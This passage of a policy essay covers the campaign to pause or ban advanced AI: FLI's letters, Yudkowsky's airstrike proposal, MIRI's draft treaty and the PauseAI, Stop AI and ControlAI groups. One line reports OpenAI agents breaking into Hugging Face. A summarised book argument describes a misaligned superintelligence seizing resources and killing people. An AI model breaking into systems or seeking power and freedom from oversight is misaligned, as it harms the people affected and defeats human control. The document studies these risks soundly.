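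Musk would have gained little from the pause as written. A six-month pause starting in late March would have ended in late September, more than a month before he offered Grok to subscribers. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 anyway. A longer pause would have helped xAI far more, and FLI had asked for "at least" six months.

The proposed pause would have affected competitors unequally whatever the signatories' motives. FLI could instead have asked each lab to stop at its own current level, but that would have preserved OpenAI's lead. No limit on training is neutral between a leader and its followers, which is partly why critics could make a similar charge against Anthropic and OpenAI when they called for limits in 2026.

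The charge also applies to very few people. Most signatories had no AI company to protect, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are university researchers.

Musk's money raises a separate doubt about FLI itself, which Hendrix described as "funded and advised by Elon Musk". Tegmark said Musk had no role in drafting the letter, which answers the suspicion that Musk commissioned it. FLI's policy is to take no money from AI companies, but that does not rule out money from a person who owns one. The Musk Foundation made its gift in 2021, two years before xAI existed, and this timing is a better defense of FLI than the policy. Musk can't have made the gift to help xAI, though it could have made FLI friendlier to him.

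None of this affects whether the argument for a pause is sound. Readers who took Musk's signature on the letter as expert testimony have good reason to give it less weight because of his motives, but that reason does not apply to Bengio or Russell.

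## Calls to shut down large training runs and to bind states by treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the 2023 letter because he thought FLI was asking for far too little. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California, and according to Business Insider had worked since 2001 on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay published in *Time* on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky (2023) called a six-month moratorium better than none and said he respected the signatories, but he thought they had understated the danger.

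### What Yudkowsky wanted instead

FLI had written about AI that competes with humans at ordinary tasks, but Yudkowsky was worried about the later stage when AI is smarter than people. He expected that building such a system under anything like current conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth. He thought survival was possible in principle, but Futurism quoted him as saying it would take preparation, new scientific insights and probably something other than "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", his description of today's models.

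FLI's six-month pause made little sense on this view. Researchers had taken more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long, or about 30 years. He also thought researchers would get no second attempt, because a failure would kill the people who might have learned from it.

*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduced Yudkowsky's demands at length. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold, and quickly make agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. They would also cap the compute anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap over the years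 as algorithms became more efficient. This falling cap was a better design than FLI's threshold, which was fixed at GPT-4.

He argued that if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted diplomats to put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and allied nuclear powers to accept some risk of such an exchange.

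### The outcry over airstrikes

This passage drew most of the attention. In Futurism's words, Yudkowsky's solution was to shut AI down "by any means necessary". On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already took AI risk seriously, several commenters were appalled. One thought he would discredit the field and alienate people who might otherwise have helped. Another pointed out that he was proposing to attack countries that had never joined the treaty, which goes well beyond enforcing it.

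His defenders replied that he was only being frank about what non-proliferation involves. They argued that a country that openly built biological weapons could also expect escalating pressure and perhaps force, whether or not it had signed the convention against them. One commenter noted that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007, and that neither raid led to war. Another answered that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, whereas China has them.

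Much of the disagreement was about the probability of doom. One critic accepted that the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put that probability above 99% on the present course, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. Even below 20%, whether the plan makes sense depends on how much the threat of strikes would reduce the risk of extinction, how much it would raise the risk of nuclear war, and how much worse extinction would be than nuclear war. Nobody has good estimates of the first two, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war without stopping the training.

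Yudkowsky responded in an addendum dated 30 March, which he published with the essay on the forum LessWrong. He objected that critics had presented a call for law and treaty as a call for violence. He argued that every law ultimately rests on force and that an effective treaty may mean sanctions or war, so an honest advocate should say so openly. This answers the charge that he was inciting violence by individuals, but it does not reduce the danger of a strike on a nuclear power.

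Within two days of the essay, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at a White House press briefing, telling the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert was predicting that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed and told him his delivery was "quite something", according to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*. Reporters laughed too. According to Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room With Grilling*, Doocy said that everyone would die unless there was an indefinite pause, but Yudkowsky's prediction applied only if somebody built superhuman AI with roughly current methods.

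### A warning without a demand

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei), none of whom had backed FLI's proposed pause. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed.

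The statement named a danger but didn't ask anyone to stop anything, so the executives could sign it and continue training. It was acceptable both to people who wanted to close the laboratories and to people who believed a careful company should build the technology first. It is therefore good evidence that the fear of extinction had reached the top of the industry, but not that the signatories supported a halt. Advocates of a halt have sometimes blurred this distinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the statement to claim a broad consensus about the threat, then proposes a treaty that most of these executives have never endorsed.

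### MIRI turns to advocacy

Scher and his colleagues work for MIRI, which for most of its history did technical research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. By the end of 2020, its leaders had concluded that their main line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that MIRI would now give priority to policy and public communication, and work towards an international agreement to halt progress on smarter-than-human AI. He thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

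Its biggest effort to reach the public was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, in September 2025. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. They start from the fact that nobody can read a trained model's goals in its weights or write a chosen goal into them. They expect this to produce a machine whose aims only resemble what its developers wanted. They compare this with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced a species that invented contraception.

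A superintelligence with such aims would want resources and freedom from interference. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of using the planet for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win, but they argue that a chess amateur can be sure of losing to a top program without predicting its moves. They conclude that the only safe course is for every country to stop.

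Reviewers disagreed about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The Guardian*, David Shariatmadari found its case clear, though its conclusions were hard to accept. The blogger Scott Alexander was broadly sympathetic, but he thought the risk was lower than Yudkowsky and Soares did and found their fictional takeover scenario unconvincing. The philosopher William MacAskill thought the book's comparison between AI training and evolution was weak, because developers can test a model in many situations and retrain it. He and Clara Collier, editor of *Asterisk* magazine, objected that the argument depends on a sudden leap in AI ability that the book does too little to justify.

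This last criticism seems to me the important one to answer, but a treaty needs a weaker premise than the book's.

If AI abilities grow gradually, developers may catch and correct bad aims in weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Extinction would then no longer be close to certain, though it could still be likely enough to justify a halt.

### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues argue from that weaker premise in their draft, which MIRI published in November 2025, saying that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Most respondents gave a lower figure, but nuclear power regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller than 10%.

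The draft treaty has fifteen articles. In Article I, each state promises not to build superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from building it. The promise also covers work that "materially" advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It also treats any unauthorised work above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent.

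Article III gives control to an Executive Council whose first members, the United States and China, each have a veto. A technical body does the daily work. Its director can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they think no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

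Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer must hand over its code and data for review, use only approved techniques and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs are unrestricted. For models that already exist, the ban on further training starts at 10^23, since nobody can recall weights that are already public. The upper limit is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars. Yudkowsky had considered only one exception, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, and would have dropped it if it complicated matters.

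**Control of chips.** Under Article V, states have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and bring it into a declared facility. Owners keep their chips and can go on running existing models. The number 16 follows from the training limits. At 8-bit precision and half of full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second, so the time to reach the lower limit is:

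10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

Reaching 10^24 takes a hundred times as long. Scher and colleagues give these times for larger clusters:

| H100-equivalent chips | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours |

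The draft needs inspectors inside data centres because a large one could break the limit in an afternoon, as the bottom row shows. Satellites and power records can reveal a site with 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

Article VI would require new chips to be tracked from the factory to a declared site. This is probably the most practical part of the plan, because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest patterns. Sales to countries outside the treaty would normally be refused. Article VII covers how the chips are used. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also slow the connections between chips, since training needs far more bandwidth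 than running a finished model. If these measures didn't give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Article VIII, the most intrusive part of the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, restricts research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips but leaves specific applications alone. They regret this restriction but consider it necessary because the compute needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without telling the inspectors. Article IX therefore requires states to punish forbidden research, and allows researchers to be interviewed and auditors to be placed inside some organisations. Monitoring the top companies is feasible because they employ only roughly 5,000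 technical staff, but a few people working on a new method with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

Article X of the draft treaty relies on national intelligence services, protected whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to detect violations, with access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, in the case where distrust is greatest. To settle disputes, Article XI gives states 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain.

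Article XII would write Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal into a treaty. A state with credible evidence that someone is pursuing superintelligence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force, whether or not the target had joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues add limits that Yudkowsky's essay lacked. Force must be proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort, and it can't be a pretext for conquest or regime change. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and other members agree not to retaliate. But the Council reviews the action only afterwards, and countries outside the treaty haven't agreed to these terms, so a nuclear-armed non-member could still treat a strike as an act of war.

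The last three articles cover revision and withdrawal. Under Article XIII, the technical body tests permitted models to see whether the limits are still low enough. Article XIV lets the Council amend the treaty by consensus and requires a review conference every three years. Article XV sets no end date for the agreement. A state may leave with twelve months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains open to attack under Article XII. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons anyway.

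They also accept that their plan would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead and create powers that a government could abuse. They answer the concern about abuse by arguing that the present race could leave perhaps ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison is reasonable only if superintelligence is near, because the surveillance would start immediately. They expect the halt to last until researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems, even if that takes decades.

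Scher and colleagues believed that the measures would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but saw no political will to adopt them. They suggested starting with hotlines and advance notice of large training runs. The plan becomes weaker with delay because it mainly restricts training and leaves people free to run existing models. If those models can do AI research, inspectors must also check what the models are working on, which is harder. A year later, Amodei was asking for a waiting period before a new model is used to help build the next one.

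### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Other campaigners sought a narrower agreement between governments. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage, asks for international prohibitions on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. It opened on 22 September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories and over 50 organisations, according to the OECD, and later passed 300 signatories and 90 organisations. The organisers wanted governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, with working rules and robust enforcement.

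The organisers did not commit signatories to any particular red line. Their examples include bans on giving AI control of nuclear launches, on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that nobody can shut down after losing control of them. Most of these bans would not restrict ordinary frontier training, which helps to explain why the signatories include the protest group PauseAI as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton. Zhipu, whose chief executive apparently signed the 2023 letter, joined under its newer name, Z.ai. As with the one-sentence statement, the organisers attracted a wider range of signatories by leaving the hardest choices for later.

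By the middle of 2026 the campaign had produced no agreement between governments. The organisers reported six workshops in five countries, contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries, and a UNESCO subgroup refining possible red lines. Participants repeatedly named the same six concerns, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The organisers had hoped states would endorse a first set of red lines at the February summit in India, but they reported only a workshop there.

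The organisers' plan for the end of the year was also more modest than the call itself. They would have been satisfied if the UN General Assembly took up a resolution inviting negotiations, or if a group of willing countries announced talks on a treaty. Either would start a process without prohibiting anything. The organisers had allowed fifteen months, while the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent negotiation between two governments that could already count each other's missiles.

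## The pause-advocacy groups

MIRI and the organisers of the red-lines call wrote mainly for governments and experts. Among other campaigners with the same worry, PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI have mostly protested, while ControlAI has lobbied politicians one at a time.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, the head of a Dutch software firm, put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He took the name from the 2023 letter, and FLI is now the group's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Five people came to the first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

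In an October 2024 proposal, PauseAI (2024) calls for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It wants individual countries to start at once, especially the United States, or even California alone. Its main aim is a treaty, because it doesn't expect any country or company to hold back for long while rivals continue.

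World leaders would agree on the treaty at a summit, and every member of the United Nations would sign it. It would set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the agency's approval to train any model above a certain size. They would need approval again to deploy it, after outside experts had tested it for dangerous capabilities. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. Enforcement would include tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and chip factories, and rewarding whistleblowers. Narrow systems, such as those that look for cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

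Unlike FLI, PauseAI gives a numerical threshold for models more powerful than GPT-4. A model qualifies if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 operations to train, or is likely to outperform GPT-4. The last test requires a forecast. PauseAI's example threshold for needing approval is oddly low, at one billion parameters, which is smaller than OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. At that level, ordinary university projects would need permission from an international agency. Getting every UN member to sign would also be harder than getting the United States and China to agree, which MIRI's draft treaty depends on.

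PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems, so the pause might never end. It also expects that consumer hardware will one day be enough to train them. To prepare for that, it suggests restricting the publication of more efficient training methods, much as states restrict illegal pornography, and limiting chip improvements. These are drastic measures for a group that presents itself as moderate, though MIRI's draft contains similar ones.

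In 2025 PauseAI accused Google of breaking voluntary safety commitments it had signed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests, which it published only weeks later. PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that summer, and in August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter it had organised. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The politicians were asking for much less than a pause, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

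PauseAI's protests have grown from a very small base. On 13 May 2024, before the Seoul summit, it held protests in 14 cities, and about 20 people came to the London protest, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024). A London protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and a new group called Pull the Plug marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the day.

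Many of the marchers came for reasons other than the risk of extinction. Transformer's reporter met illustrators who accused AI companies of stealing their work and people worried about the water that data centres use. These concerns increase turnout, but a halt to frontier training would do little for an illustrator whose pictures are already in the training data.

The marchers also asked the chief executives of the leading companies to say publicly that they supported a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules (PauseAI, 2026). PauseAI pointed out that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already backed a pause in principle.

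News about AI seems to have brought PauseAI more volunteers than the marches did. Sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In September, 681 people signed up in the week that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. These are PauseAI's own figures, reported in *Pull the plug*, an October Guardian article reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. By October, PauseAI had member groups in 17 countries and had just held protests in Paris, London and Berlin.

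Pause-advocacy groups have had more trouble finding money than volunteers. PauseAI UK's funding from the global organisation ran only to the end of June 2026, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. The British group survived, and in November it again drew hundreds of people to a protest in London, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. One marcher wanted an "immediate moratorium" on training the largest systems until people can do it safely.

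### PauseAI US

PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI. In their argument that AI safety needs a mass movement, da Rui and Fournes note that their case is for PauseAI and that the American group has its own leaders and approach. Holly Elmore founded PauseAI US and runs it from Berkeley. She has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank.

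In a September 2024 planning paper, PauseAI US (2024) set a fundraising goal of $50,000, reasoning that a modest target would bring in money sooner than a target of $100,000 or $1 million. The group argued for working in the United States because most of the leading AI companies are there.

Elmore combines lawful protest with lobbying. In April 2026 her group demonstrated on Capitol Hill and met members of Congress, which she described to Goldman as "democratic change through democratic means". She said the organisation vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message so that nobody associates it with extreme views. She said she had already expelled two activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who wanted to break the law in protest.

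### Stop AI

Kirchner and Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. Its members want a permanent international ban on developing AI that could match or surpass people, because they think such AI will probably lead to human extinction. Reichstadter had a long record of civil disobedience, and in 2022 he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

In Stop AI's best-known action, on 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. Police told them they could keep protesting on the pavement nearby, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. Several refused to move, including Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties. Police had also arrested Stop AI members at other blockades, but Kaufmyn was the first to stand trial in San Francisco.

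Her lawyer planned a necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. This would have required the jury to consider how dangerous OpenAI's work is, and the defence wanted Sam Altman to testify. In November 2025 someone from the defence team served him with a subpoena on stage during a public conversation at a San Francisco theatre. The court quashed it a month later, as Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported. Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 letter, did testify for the defence.

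In June 2026 the jury rejected Kaufmyn's argument and found her guilty on four misdemeanour counts. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins welcomed the verdict as a rejection of the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Her office listed interference with a business among the convictions, but Kaufmyn's lawyer said the judge had dismissed that count on free-speech grounds. The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

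Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August. News reports described her as the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, which is right only if it means a sentence after a conviction, because officers had booked Reichstadter into the county jail the previous December for allegedly breaking a court order to keep away from OpenAI. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* reported that David Krueger, an AI safety researcher in Montreal, thought Kaufmyn might go down in history as "the Rosa Parks of AI risk". That comparison seems overstated. About 20 supporters came when Stop AI announced her sentence outside City Hall.

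By then Stop AI had lost both its founders. In late 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders, Matthew Hall, during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared within days. Members, afraid of what he might do, alerted the police and OpenAI. Callers told police that he had threatened to go to the company's San Francisco offices and kill people, and OpenAI told its staff to shelter in place.

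No attack followed. Kirchner, who was 27, was still missing the following July, according to Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal article. Everything known about his state of mind comes from friends, former colleagues and the callers, and he has not responded to their accounts. Stop AI says it also removed Reichstadter in 2025.

Five people now lead the group. It still protests outside AI companies, but in June Kaufmyn said it was shifting its focus to San Francisco's City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". In August she repeated the call for a global ban.

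### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He called on the company's managers, directors and staff to stop their work immediately and repair the harm they had already done. Days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Reichstadter ended his hunger strike after 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes.

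Neither company responded, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026), though newspapers and technology sites covered the strikes. A hunger strike pressures its target mainly through the risk that someone will die while the public watches, and in September 2025 too few people were watching closely for that risk to trouble either company.

Trazzi later organised a campaign called Stop the AI Race, which has a single demand, that the head of every major AI lab commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. This is shrewder than Reichstadter's demand because a conditional promise doesn't require a company to do anything until its rivals join in. Hassabis came close to making such a promise in January 2026, when a Bloomberg journalist asked him about a collective pause and he answered, "I think so." But he named no terms, and such a promise means little until somebody defines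 "credibly".

Nearly 200 people joined Trazzi's march past the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI that March. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports about 400 people at a second march on 11 July, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reports just over 200. The companies did not answer the demand directly.

Larger organisations joined the campaign in the autumn. Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions launched in August, held a walkout to "freeze AI" in 50 American cities on 20 October. Only about two dozen people turned up at OpenAI's offices, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Stop the AI Race, the environmental group Sunrise Movement and a national nurses' union among the partners, but not PauseAI US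 or Stop AI.

### Disruption and violence

PauseAI's leaders have rejected lawbreaking from early on. In 2024 one of them told a reporter that they were not the type of person "to lead a movement that isn't completely legal". Maxime Fournes, who now runs the global organisation, thinks direct action is "extremely counterproductive" because it sets off an "immune response" in society and lets AI companies dismiss the whole movement as criminal. Yet PauseAI organised its biggest London march with Pull the Plug, whose members broke into a dinner in October to shout at an Nvidia executive. Either Fournes's colleagues worry less than he does, or they think a lawful march with such a partner does little damage.

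On 10 April 2026, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, a 20-year-old man, had posted on the public forums of PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI said he had written 34 messages on its server over two years and that none explicitly called for violence, though in one he wrote that it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and left after hearing that it would. Both groups condemned the attack and denied that he had ever been a member.

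Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, agreed that Elmore never advocates violence, but argued that telling anxious young people that extinction is imminent can radicalise some of them anyway. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against lumping together people who want regulation and people who want to destroy machines. He thought that ignoring the campaigners' concerns was more likely to lead to violence, as he said had happened with the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who broke machinery.

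Weiss-Blatt's mechanism is plausible, but one attack can't settle the question. Campaigners who honestly expect a catastrophe can hardly keep quiet about it, and company executives have issued much the same warning. The groups can control whether they tolerate talk of violence. By their own accounts they did not, and Stop AI's members reported their co-founder to the police. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made nonviolent organising more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do". The threat remains, and in September vandals broke windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and left graffiti about burning data centres.

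Nobody seems to have tested how anti-AI protests affect support for a pause, so the best evidence comes from other movements. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) and found that people who learned of extreme tactics such as blocking roads felt less in common with the protesters and supported their cause less. But Markus Ostarek and colleagues found that after Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in 2022, Britons who had become more aware of the group also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation.

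The two findings are compatible, because a blockade can hurt the group that stages it and still make more moderate groups look reasonable. If that holds for AI, Stop AI may have helped PauseAI, provided that the public can tell them apart, which many people probably can't because the names are so similar.

Polls suggest that protest did not create public support for a pause. In 2024, when its London protest drew about 20 people, PauseAI was already claiming that 64% to 69% of Americans favoured one. The attack on Altman's home did not visibly shrink the movement either, as sign-ups and most of the crowds were larger afterwards. But sign-ups and crowds reflect people who were already sympathetic, so they are weak evidence of how the attack affected everyone else.

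### ControlAI

ControlAI works on policy rather than street protest, which keeps it out of the argument about disruption. Its head, Andrea Miotti, and three co-authors published its three-phase plan, *A Narrow Path*, in October 2024. In the first phase, countries would pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The laws would ban AI systems that can improve other AI systems or break out of the environment they run in, and would require licenses for the most capable models. In the second phase, an international system would keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. Scientists would work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control only in the third phase.

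ControlAI tries to meet every relevant politician, explain the risk of extinction bluntly and ask for public support. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026) argues that countries won't make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence until their leaders take it as seriously as nuclear war. Once enough leaders do, their countries could use inspections and sanctions, as they have against nuclear proliferation.

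ControlAI's campaign began in Britain in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, about three of its 9 to 15 employees brief British politicians, and roughly half of the politicians who were not already supporters sign after a meeting. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who refuse, so the rate may fall as the campaign reaches the others. Emails from the public have achieved much less. British subscribers sent over 10,000, which won perhaps five to ten signatures.

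The number of supporters rose quickly from late 2025. ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th supporter on 11 November, less than a week after its 85th. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reported that the 100th came in December.

| Date | Country | Lawmakers backing ControlAI's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2025 | United Kingdom | 85 |
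| 11 November 2025 | United Kingdom | 90 |
| 11 December 2025 | United Kingdom | More than 100 |
| January 2026 | United Kingdom | More than 110 |
| 5 May 2026 | United Kingdom | 125, of whom 93 sit at Westminster and 32 in devolved legislatures |
| June 2026 | Canada | Members of both houses, including one MP signing for the Bloc Québécois MPs |

The British supporters signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which says that experts have warned of extinction and that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to deliver the binding regulation it had already promised. The supporters have not asked for a pause or a ban. Opposition politicians can easily support the statement, and government politicians can do so without much difficulty. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary.

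lgonza and a co-author rank the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they disclose the conflict of interest. Their comparison also flatters ControlAI a little. It sets 125 supporters in 16 months against the 87 that the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, won in about a year. But all 87 were MPs, while only about half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters sit in the House of Commons, which is some 7% of its members. The People's Pledge did have well-connected leaders and a cause that voters already knew, so ControlAI's record is still impressive for a small team with neither.

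ControlAI has far less access to ministers than the AI industry. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. ControlAI's supporters have obtained two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 one supporter, Alex Sobel, proposed an amendment that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI has also given the prime minister's office a draft bill.

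ControlAI asks for more in Canada, where it wants the government to negotiate a verified international regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Supporters include Judy Sgro, a former cabinet minister, and Senator Kim Pate. One employee met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. In the United States, staff had briefed 18 members of Congress and people in more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026, though being briefed does not commit anyone to supporting the group's proposals.

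Connor Leahy, who signed the 2023 letter as head of Conjecture, became ControlAI's US director in March 2026. ControlAI says its American campaign has helped people send more than 195,000 messages urging their representatives to support a law against superintelligence. The number of people involved is smaller, since by January some 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had sent about 160,000 messages, or roughly five each.

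In *Time* in September 2026, Miotti urged governments to prohibit superintelligence, a considerably stronger demand than the one his 125 British supporters had signed on to.

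## The 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, FLI published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, a demand that Miotti repeated in *Time* eleven months later. The statement has more than twice as many signatories as the six-month pause letter. FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), now displays the date 27 March 2026, but many news reports of the launch, including AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), are dated 22 October 2025.

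### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that the work would proceed "safely and controllably".

The proposed ban covers development, so a company could not build superintelligence even for its own use. FLI did not specify where development begins. A training run that might produce superintelligence surely counts, but it is unclear whether a paper on a better training method does. MIRI's draft treaty, published the following month, would also restrict some research of that kind.

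FLI's preamble defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, Hardin wrote "most cognitive tasks" instead. The difference could matter a great deal in a law, because a system that beat everyone at three-quarters of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would be superintelligence under the press release but not under the preamble. *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’* (Nolan, 2025) described a machine that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, which sounds like an even stricter definition.

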